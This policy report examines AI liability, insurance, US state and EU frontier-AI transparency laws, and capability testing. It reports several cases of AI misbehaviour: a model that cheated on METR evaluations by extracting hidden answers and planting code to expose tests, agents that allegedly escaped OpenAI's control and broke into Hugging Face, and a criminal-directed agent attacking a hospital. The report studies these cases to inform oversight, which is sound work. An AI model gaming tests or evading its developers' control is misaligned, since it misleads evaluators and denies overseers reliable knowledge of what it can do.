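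A $200 billion cap would also exceed what commercial insurers will cover. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) puts their limit for one company at about $20 billion, which would leave about $180 billion without commercial coverage. He suggests that the government could insure such risks and charge developers a premium based on how dangerous their work is. That would answer the subsidy objection if officials could set the premium correctly, but they would have no history of AI catastrophes to base it on.

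### Toxic waste and thinly capitalised firms

The Price-Anderson Act makes sure that somebody can pay for a nuclear accident. Where the law has no such requirement, companies may move dangerous work to firms that can't pay for the harm they cause. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) describes an extreme case. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and both companies illegally discharged the chemical into the James River. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth $32 by then and never paid.

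Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for signs that companies commonly separate their assets from dangerous work to limit their liability. Workers exposed to toxic substances may fall ill decades later, which gives a company plenty of time to do this. The study analysed where small firms entered the American economy between 1967 and 1980, when liability for such illnesses increased. Entry was especially high in industries with large potential liabilities. That fits the theory, but many other changes in those years could also have attracted small firms. The finding is most relevant to AI harms that take years to appear.

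Alberini and Austin studied the effect of strict liability on accidents by comparing injuries from chemical spills across states and years. The federal Superfund law of 1980 made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up the worst toxic sites, and states then passed their own laws for other sites. Twenty-seven states had chosen strict liability by 1987 and forty by 1995, while the rest relied on negligence.

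Strict liability appeared to cut injuries by about half in an analysis that modelled states' choice to adopt it. States with many past spills were more likely to have adopted strict liability, so simpler comparisons can make it look harmful. States that used it had more than twice as many injuries as states with similar industry under negligence, and the gap was still about 40% after allowing for fixed differences between states. A separate check, using only the states with strict liability, found a slower improvement of roughly 10% over five years. The estimated effect deserves caution because its sign changes with the method, but a simple comparison of AI laws could be just as misleading if states pass them in response to accidents.

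The study also found signs that risk had shifted to smaller firms. In strict liability states, a 1% increase in the number of small manufacturing plants was associated with 1.24% more injuries, while the number of large plants had no detectable association with injuries. In negligence states, injuries rose with the number of large plants. *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Alberini and Austin, 1998) had already found that small firms caused a disproportionate share of acid, ammonia and chlorine spills under strict liability, but it found no link between the liability rule and spills of halogenated solvents. Another version of the 1999 paper, also called *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, adds that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes without necessarily becoming more numerous.

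The Supreme Court's 1998 ruling in *United States v. Bestfoods* allowed a cleaner test because it set one rule for the whole country, so no state had chosen the change in response to its own spills. Some federal appeals courts had made parent companies pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's site if the parent could have controlled the subsidiary. The Supreme Court limited this to parents that had directly operated the polluting facility. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) compared plants in regions where the ruling gave parents new protection with plants in regions where the narrow rule already applied.

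Over the next five years, the newly protected plants increased their toxic ground pollution by 5–9% relative to the others. They also cut back on pollution-reducing changes to their production processes by 15–17%. Output and employment did not detectably change. The extra pollution came mainly from subsidiaries in weak financial health, as the judgment-proof model predicts.

This is the strongest of the pollution studies, but it does not compare strict liability with negligence, because Superfund liability was strict both before and after the ruling. The ruling changed only how much of the parent's money was at risk. The closest parallel in AI would be a large company that puts a risky model into a subsidiary with few assets. The ARCH Act distinguishes managers from passive investors much as *Bestfoods* did, so a parent that stayed out of the subsidiary's daily management might escape liability.

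Companies can also restructure before an accident to reduce their exposure to liability. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) describes how companies reacted to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which in effect removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills. Shell and Elf Aquitaine said they would cut back shipments to the United States in their own vessels. One Texas trader offered to take ownership of refiners' oil while it was at sea, for a fee of at least ten cents a barrel. The share of ocean-going tankers in US trade owned by single-ship companies rose from 29.6% in 1980 to 45.5% in 1991, although most of that period came before the Act.

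A later study found that toxic emissions were 39% higher with each added corporate layer, according to the Strategic Management Society's summary, *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. The layers may not have caused the pollution, since companies have good reason to put their dirtiest plants in separate subsidiaries.

Training a frontier model costs far more than buying a tanker, which limits how far developers could go in this direction. But a company with very little money can fine-tune a model or run an agent service.

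### Vaccines and lost benefits

Childhood vaccines are the usual example of liability driving a useful product off the market. In the early 1980s, American parents sued makers of the whooping cough vaccine, which they believed had caused brain damage in their children. Manufacturers left the market, and by the end of 1984 supplies were so short that federal health officials advised doctors to postpone booster doses. The list price of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough rose from less than a dollar a dose to more than $11 in 1986, mostly to cover liability costs.

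Congress responded in 1986 with a no-fault scheme for vaccine injuries. An injured person first claims from a federal fund. A tax on each dose pays for the fund, at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. If a listed injury appears within a set time after vaccination, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. Claimants can reject the award and sue the manufacturer, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that they cannot sue over the vaccine's design.

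This history supports Hylton's point about benefits that a producer can't collect. A vaccinated child also protects other children, whose parents pay the manufacturer nothing. But the vaccine earned its makers little, so a few large claims could outweigh the profit. A frontier developer with billions in revenue has more reason to stay in the market. Later research largely failed to support the claim that the vaccine caused brain damage, so the withdrawal was partly a response to unreliable findings about causation. Such findings would be a danger in AI cases under negligence as well as strict liability.

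The vaccine compensation scheme would be hard to copy for AI because it depends on a list of injuries that doctors can recognise, and no such list exists for AI. The tax also does little to improve safety, because it is the same for every manufacturer. The government relies on its approval process to keep dangerous vaccines off the market.

### Public reports and confidential ones

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American plants above a certain size must report how much of each listed chemical they release every year, and the EPA publishes the figures. The law doesn't limit releases, but reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half between 1988 and the late 1990s.

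Some of that fall may not have happened. Plants usually estimate their releases, so they can report a reduction just by changing how they calculate them. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match the measured concentrations. For lead and nitric acid, the pattern of digits in the reports also suggested inaccurate reporting. Other environmental rules became stricter in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of the real improvement came from disclosure.

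Akey and Appel's emissions figures also come from plants' own reports. Subsidiaries might have reported more honestly once their parents had less to fear, which would look like an increase in pollution. The drop in pollution-reducing investment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, though the investment figures are self-reported too.

An outsider can check a factory's chemical emissions report by measuring the air nearby. No comparable instrument can check a developer's claim that its safeguards work, so published AI reports are likely to need independent testing even more than the chemical reports did.

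Aviation gets some of its most useful information from confidential reports. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a ridge near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national system for confidential reporting of such near misses.

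NASA runs the US Aviation Safety Reporting System so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, as long as there was no crime or accident. The system has collected well over a million reports, but their number doesn't measure safety because pilots choose whether to report. There is also no comparison group to show how many crashes the system has prevented.

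A similar system for AI could reduce the fear of creating evidence for lawsuits, whereas a public duty to report incidents may increase it. Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation, where thousands of pilots fly the same approach, because a report about a frontier model's unusual behaviour might identify one of a handful of developers.

### When insurers make an industry safer

Texas provides some of the best evidence that compulsory insurance can reduce harm. From 2001 it required oil and gas drillers to buy insurance for environmental damage that they could not pay for themselves. Insurers set premiums according to each driller's finances and safety record. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used the change to study how firms had behaved when bankruptcy protected them. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations of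 water protection rules fell noticeably among small drillers but did not change meaningfully among large ones. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst records left the industry. Most of their production moved to larger firms with better records.

The insurers could use drillers' past violations to judge their risk. AI developers have little comparable history, and models change quickly. Trout (2025) therefore considers more generally when insurance reduces harm. Insurance can also increase harm through moral hazard, when a company takes less care because someone else will pay. An insurer makes the industry safer only if its inspections, pricing and conditions of cover outweigh this effect. Insurers have sometimes failed at this, for example by underpricing cover to win customers or by encouraging companies to comply only on paper and hide information.

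Trout expects insurers to improve safety most where other pressures for it are weak. A company loses customers if its product injures buyers, but it may not lose them if a catastrophe mainly injures strangers. He thinks insurance might also correct other problems in frontier AI, including overconfident founders, a race for market share and too little spending on safety research that rivals can copy.

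His preferred model is again nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, is the only provider of nuclear liability cover. It sends engineers to inspect reactors, and they can be strict without driving customers to a rival. Nuclear companies also own a mutual insurer, which requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that conducts its own inspections. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

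Trout proposes that the law require a few major AI developers to carry catastrophe insurance, preferably through a single specialised mutual. A developer could not use a captive, an insurer that it owns itself, because the risk would stay with the developer. He thinks such a system is unlikely to develop without legislation. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject, though he says it did not fund the paper.

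The market he describes in late 2025 is very different. Few policies mention AI, but brokers expect ordinary business policies to cover most of the small losses seen so far. A general liability policy might pay if an AI agent built into a physical product injured someone, and some cyber policies might pay if a carelessly built agent made a data breach worse. Insurers have begun to withdraw this unplanned cover. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026.

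Catastrophes are largely uninsured. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payment for any single claim. An insurer might therefore refuse to pay for the $1.4 billion hospital attack because hospitals are critical infrastructure, or might pay only a small part of the loss.

Trout doubts that insurance would do much about the judgment-proof problem for the largest developers, because they are already so wealthy. In mid-2025 he judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all survive a $20 billion liability, that most start-ups could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might have to raise new money. The last part of that assessment is already out of date. He put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion, but it had passed $65 billion by the end of July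 2026, according to Reuters in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026). Not all revenue is available to pay victims, but a $20 billion policy would now add proportionately less to what such a company could pay. For developers of that size, the case for compulsory insurance depends more on whether insurers would inspect them well.

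## What transparency laws require and what developers have disclosed

Regulators, injured people considering a lawsuit, and insurers deciding whether to cover a frontier developer all need to know what the developer's models can do and how well its safeguards work. The developer holds most of this information. California and the European Union already require developers to share some of it, and New York and Illinois have passed laws that begin to apply in 2027.

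These laws impose four kinds of duty. One is to publish information that anyone can use. A hospital group can read a developer's safety report before it buys an AI agent, an insurer can use the report to set a premium, and a lawyer can compare what the company promised with what it did. Another is to report confidentially to officials, who can investigate, warn other agencies or propose new rules. Insurers and victims generally don't see these confidential reports.

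In an independent audit, an outside firm examines the company's private records and reports whether the company obeyed the law. The public learns the conclusion but little of the evidence. Whistleblower laws let employees tell officials about a danger without losing their jobs. Employees can reveal what managers would prefer to leave out, so their reports are a useful check on the other three duties.

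### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Mondaq's *California Moves To Regulate Frontier AI With A Focus On Catastrophic Risk*, that bill would have required "kill switches", safety testing and audits.

*California SB 53* (2025), cited here from AGORA's unofficial copy, covers models trained using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large developers.

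A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
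- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds the company uses, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its own models internally. The company must publish the framework, follow it and review it every year. It must also publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

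When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a report with basic facts such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in a system card, the document that developers usually publish with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards.

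Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the definition of an incident is narrow. The $400 million hospital attack would fall below the property threshold. Even the $1.4 billion attack might not count, because a criminal directed the agent and the developer could call that human oversight. The state might argue that a criminal who chose a target and left the agent to do the rest did not meaningfully oversee it.

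The break-in at Hugging Face caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion of damage, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fell under a separate category for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That category excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, and applies only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

SB 53 gives the state some regular information about models that no customer has used. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law, as are incident reports and employees' complaints. The public will learn about incidents mainly from an annual report that combines them and removes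 names. The first report is due on 1 January 2027.

The law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they reasonably believe that the company is breaking the law or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the employee who made the report every month on their response. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Employees with other jobs have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

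Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The state can fine a company for failing to publish a document, making a misleading statement, not reporting an incident or breaking its own framework. Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by July 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up that trains a frontier model with investors' money but has little revenue must still publish a release report and report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

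### New York and Illinois

The three state laws are nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI has endorsed this shared model as the basis for a national standard and calls the approach "reverse federalism".

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that the statement identifies the company and, if it is privately held, its owners, and that developers share the cost of running the system. According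 to Davis Polk, a new office within the department will administer the law.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Illinois passed SB 315 in May 2026 with support from both parties. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. The bill has the same 72-hour deadline and maximum penalties as New York's law and requires a similar registration from 2027. It differs in requiring large developers to arrange an annual independent audit from 2028.

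The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of published documents. For security, the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. The auditor then reports whether the developer substantially complied, explains any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

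Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. But the auditor verifies compliance with the law, which mostly means compliance with the developer's own framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will spend two weeks testing each model's hacking skill. An auditor who reads the contracts and logs can discover that the experts had only four days, but the law does not require the auditor to judge whether two weeks would have been enough.

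California has decided to regulate AI auditors without requiring large developers to hire them. The law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may check a company's systems for compliance with state law. They cannot audit their own work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Their reports must describe any gaps in the evidence or access they had. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry.

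These rules will not help with the first audits in Illinois, which come a year earlier. They may also be hard to satisfy, because many people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them work for the developers or recently did.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers many more models. Since 2 August 2025, a company that puts a new general-purpose model on the European market has had to keep records of how it trained and tested the model and give them to the European Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. It must also explain the model's capabilities and limits to firms that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. Of these duties, only the training-data summary applies to free and open-source models, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

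The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must evaluate and secure these models, reduce their risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act sets no minimum financial loss, so the developer would probably have to report the $400 million hospital attack if it happened in Europe.

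A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Under the Code, a developer that learns its model was involved in an incident has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still binds companies that did not sign.

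Signatories also send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They must publish summaries of these documents only when doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Europe therefore relies more than California on confidential reports and less on publication.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €60 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.8 billion.

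| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Training computation that triggers the safety duties | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
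| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes | No, though the Code often calls for outside evaluators |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

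### How much developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies reveal about their main models. Researchers check each company against 100 indicators covering how it built the model, what the model can do and how people use it. The company gets a point for each indicator its disclosures satisfy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor et al., 2025) scored 13 companies, which averaged about 40 points. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The largest American developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored near the middle. Companies revealed least about their training data, the computation they used and what happened after release.

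The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in the latest edition, partly because the index changed. The researchers added harder questions about data and monitoring, and they scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The 2025 edition appeared before SB 53 took effect, so it can serve as a baseline for that law but cannot show whether the law works. A company earns a high score by answering many questions, whether or not its model is safe.

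*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%. Almost none of the frameworks set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or named a level of capability at which the company would pause development.

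The criteria reflect the researchers' view of good practice, and a company may do more in private than it writes down. Still, the low scores matter because SB 53 legally requires developers to follow these documents, so a developer that has never said when it would pause cannot break the law by failing to pause.

### What one system card revealed

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026 shows how an outsider can use such a document. OpenAI said in the system card that it was treating the model as "High" in cybersecurity, the second-highest level in its published framework. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule this out.

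The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared the card with the framework and alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53. The group said the framework required special safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, before OpenAI released a model at this level, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that the model could not.

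The Midas Project could spot the possible violation without special access because both documents were public. Other researchers could pay for access to the model and run publicly available hacking tests, though the model's safeguards might block some of them. But they could not inspect OpenAI's private tests, run the model without safeguards or question the experts whose judgment settled the matter, and the card did not contain enough information to resolve the dispute. An auditor of the kind Illinois will require could examine the missing records, but might still struggle to determine what an ambiguous promise meant.

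### What officials have demanded

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI in September 2026 after the break-in at Hugging Face, and served a subpoena later that month. He sued the company on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes two claims, one for public nuisance and one under the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither claim depends on the fines in SB 53.

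Much of the dispute is about what OpenAI has disclosed. Bonta's office says OpenAI admits losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI responded to the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned and released an independent one, and notified the affected organisations. No court has ruled on the allegations.

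Both accounts could be true, because a company that publishes voluntarily chooses the subjects and can publish a great deal without answering the questions that officials consider most important. A state can ask those questions by subpoena, but it may have to go to court to get a full reply.

The suit also shows how published statements can be used as evidence. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he considers risky. That could cost OpenAI far more than a $1 million fine. But a developer that promises less gives the state fewer statements to contradict, so suits like this one may also make companies more cautious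 about what they publish.

### Vague plans and thin reports

SB 53 has a similar effect because it punishes a developer for breaking its own framework. One company might promise not to release any model that completes more than 30% of a set of network attacks until outside testers have failed to defeat its safeguards, while another promises only "appropriate safeguards" for "elevated risks". If both then release a model that completes 40% of the attacks, without any outside testing, the first company has broken the law and the second probably has not.

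A developer can also weaken a framework it has already published. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. Read literally, this would let a company drop its outside testing rule, release a model the next day, and publish and explain the change three weeks later.

Publishing safety frameworks may put pressure on companies with weak ones. Customers and insurers can compare frameworks, as Stelling and colleagues did, and may prefer the stricter company. Courts may also look at what most developers promise when deciding what reasonable care requires, so a vague framework could hurt a company in a negligence suit even if it satisfied SB 53. SB 53 and SB 315 both leave existing legal duties in place, so complying with them does not give companies the protection from liability that some other bills offer. But so far customers do not seem to have punished secrecy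 much, and several of the best-known developers have settled for middling scores on the transparency index.

Legislators could instead set minimum standards for the plans. The EU's Code partly does this by specifying in more detail how signatories should analyse risks and when they should bring in outside evaluators. However, more detailed rules go out of date sooner.

A report can also be true and tell readers very little. A large developer might write that it assessed the risk of cyberattacks, found the risk acceptable with its safeguards in place and involved an outside evaluator. Readers would not learn which tests the company ran, how the model scored or how long the evaluator had. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but it requires only "summaries" of the assessments and their results and does not specify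 how detailed they must be. Illinois calls for machine-readable summaries, which will be easier to compare but will not contain more information.

Audits would help most with this problem because an auditor can see the scores and contracts behind a summary, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Although SB 315 bars fees that depend on the result, an auditor that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. California's registry could limit this by putting lenient auditors' right to work at risk, but only if someone notices and reports the leniency.

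### Details that are dangerous to publish

Some information would help attackers as much as it would help the public. Suppose testers discover a series of questions that gets a model past its safeguards and makes it explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Publishing the questions would show criminals how to get the same instructions, but if the developer reports only that it found and fixed a weakness, outsiders can't check either claim.

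SB 53 lets developers remove details when necessary to protect public safety, national security, cybersecurity or trade secrets. The developer has to describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. These exceptions protect commercial interests as well as the public. A developer embarrassed by a test result has an incentive to find a reason to remove it, and readers cannot judge whether the reason is good.

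The usual answer is confidential filing, which would let officials read the full version without making it public. American laws make limited use of it. SB 53 requires the developer to keep the unredacted framework but does not give the state an automatic right to see it. The vetoed SB 1047 would have given the attorney general access to each developer's unredacted safety protocol, according to LegiPlex's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. In Illinois, the auditor sees everything relevant, but the developer may redact the audit report, including the copy it sends to the state.

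Officials also need enough expertise to understand what they receive and enough power to act on it. California's Office of Emergency Services can pass an incident report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but SB 53 does not let it delay a release or order a company to repair a safeguard. The European Commission has stronger powers, such as running its own tests on a model when a developer's documents are not enough.

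## How capabilities are measured and what monitoring could require

Transparency laws mostly let developers choose their own tests. A full monitoring law would specify which tests to run, when to run them, how hard the testers must try, and what must happen if a model scores too high. Parts of such a system already exist in companies' safety frameworks, government laboratories and the EU's AI Act, but the three American state laws do not combine them.

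### The parts of a monitoring rule

Suppose a legislature wants to identify models capable of the hospital attack before a criminal gets hold of one. Its rule might have eight parts.

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A model takes more than 10^26 operations to train, or a new version scores well above the last one |
| Harm | An AI agent takes over a hospital's network for someone with no hacking skill |
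| Test | The model attacks a simulated hospital network |
| Effort | Testers switch off the safeguards, supply hacking tools and continue until extra computing time stops helping |
| Human baseline | A professional would need about 20 hours |
| Threshold | The model takes over the network in at least half of its attempts |
| Recipient | The developer's board and a government agency both get the result within 72 hours |
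| Consequence | The developer must keep the model from the public until outside testers have failed to get past its safeguards |

Computation is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins. A common approximation is six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^25 operations. The EU would presume that this model poses systemic risk, but the American state laws, which start at 10^26, would not cover it.

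The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do. A developer can train a small model on a large one's answers and get much of the same ability with less computation. Rules that apply only above a certain revenue spare small companies the cost of compliance, but a start-up can train a dangerous model before it has any customers.

Earlier test results are a more direct trigger. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than the version AISI had already tested. A rule that required only one test per named model would have missed the change. Annual testing might also be too slow. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months,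 a rate that would mean almost sixfold growth in a year.

Testers' effort can change the result as much as the choice of model does. In this series, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a figure. The limited test helps track a trend, but a regulator deciding whether a model is dangerous would want to know what it can do with a determined criminal's budget.

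The score gets its meaning from comparison with a human baseline, which has its own errors. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January contains 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person at least eight hours. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, has the model attempt it, and fits a curve to the successes and failures. The curve can be written as:

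P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

- P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.
- k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

With h at four hours and k at 1, the model would complete 67% of two-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon would be one hour. These times are how long a person would take, and the model may be much faster.

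In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it planted code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
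|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (it dropped those attempts) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The results differ because the longest tasks largely determine where the curve falls to 50%. If METR counts cheating on those tasks as failure, the curve reaches 50% within the range of task lengths it tested. If it counts cheating as success, the model appears to complete almost every task, and the curve reaches 50% far beyond the longest one, where METR has no data. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no results, which is why the interval is so wide.

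None of the three scoring methods is simply correct. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for a shortcut that real work may not offer, although a regulator worried about hacking might find the shortcut itself alarming. If a law set its threshold at 40 hours, a normal working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below it under the first method and above it under the other two. The law would therefore have to specify the scoring method before anyone ran the test.

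METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This outside judgment therefore relied partly on evidence from the developer.

### A simulated network attack

AISI also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack. Taking over its simulated company network, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, starting with exploring the network. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The newer version finished in 6 of 10.

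The success rate seems to have doubled, but ten attempts are too few to be confident of that. For 3 successes in 10, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 65%. If the true success rate were 7%, three or more successes would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would be equally rare. For 6 successes in 10, the interval runs from 26% to 88%, so the two intervals overlap from 26% to 65%.

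Two intervals can overlap even when a difference is real, so it is better to compare the two versions directly. If they were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as six to three about 37% of the time. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%.

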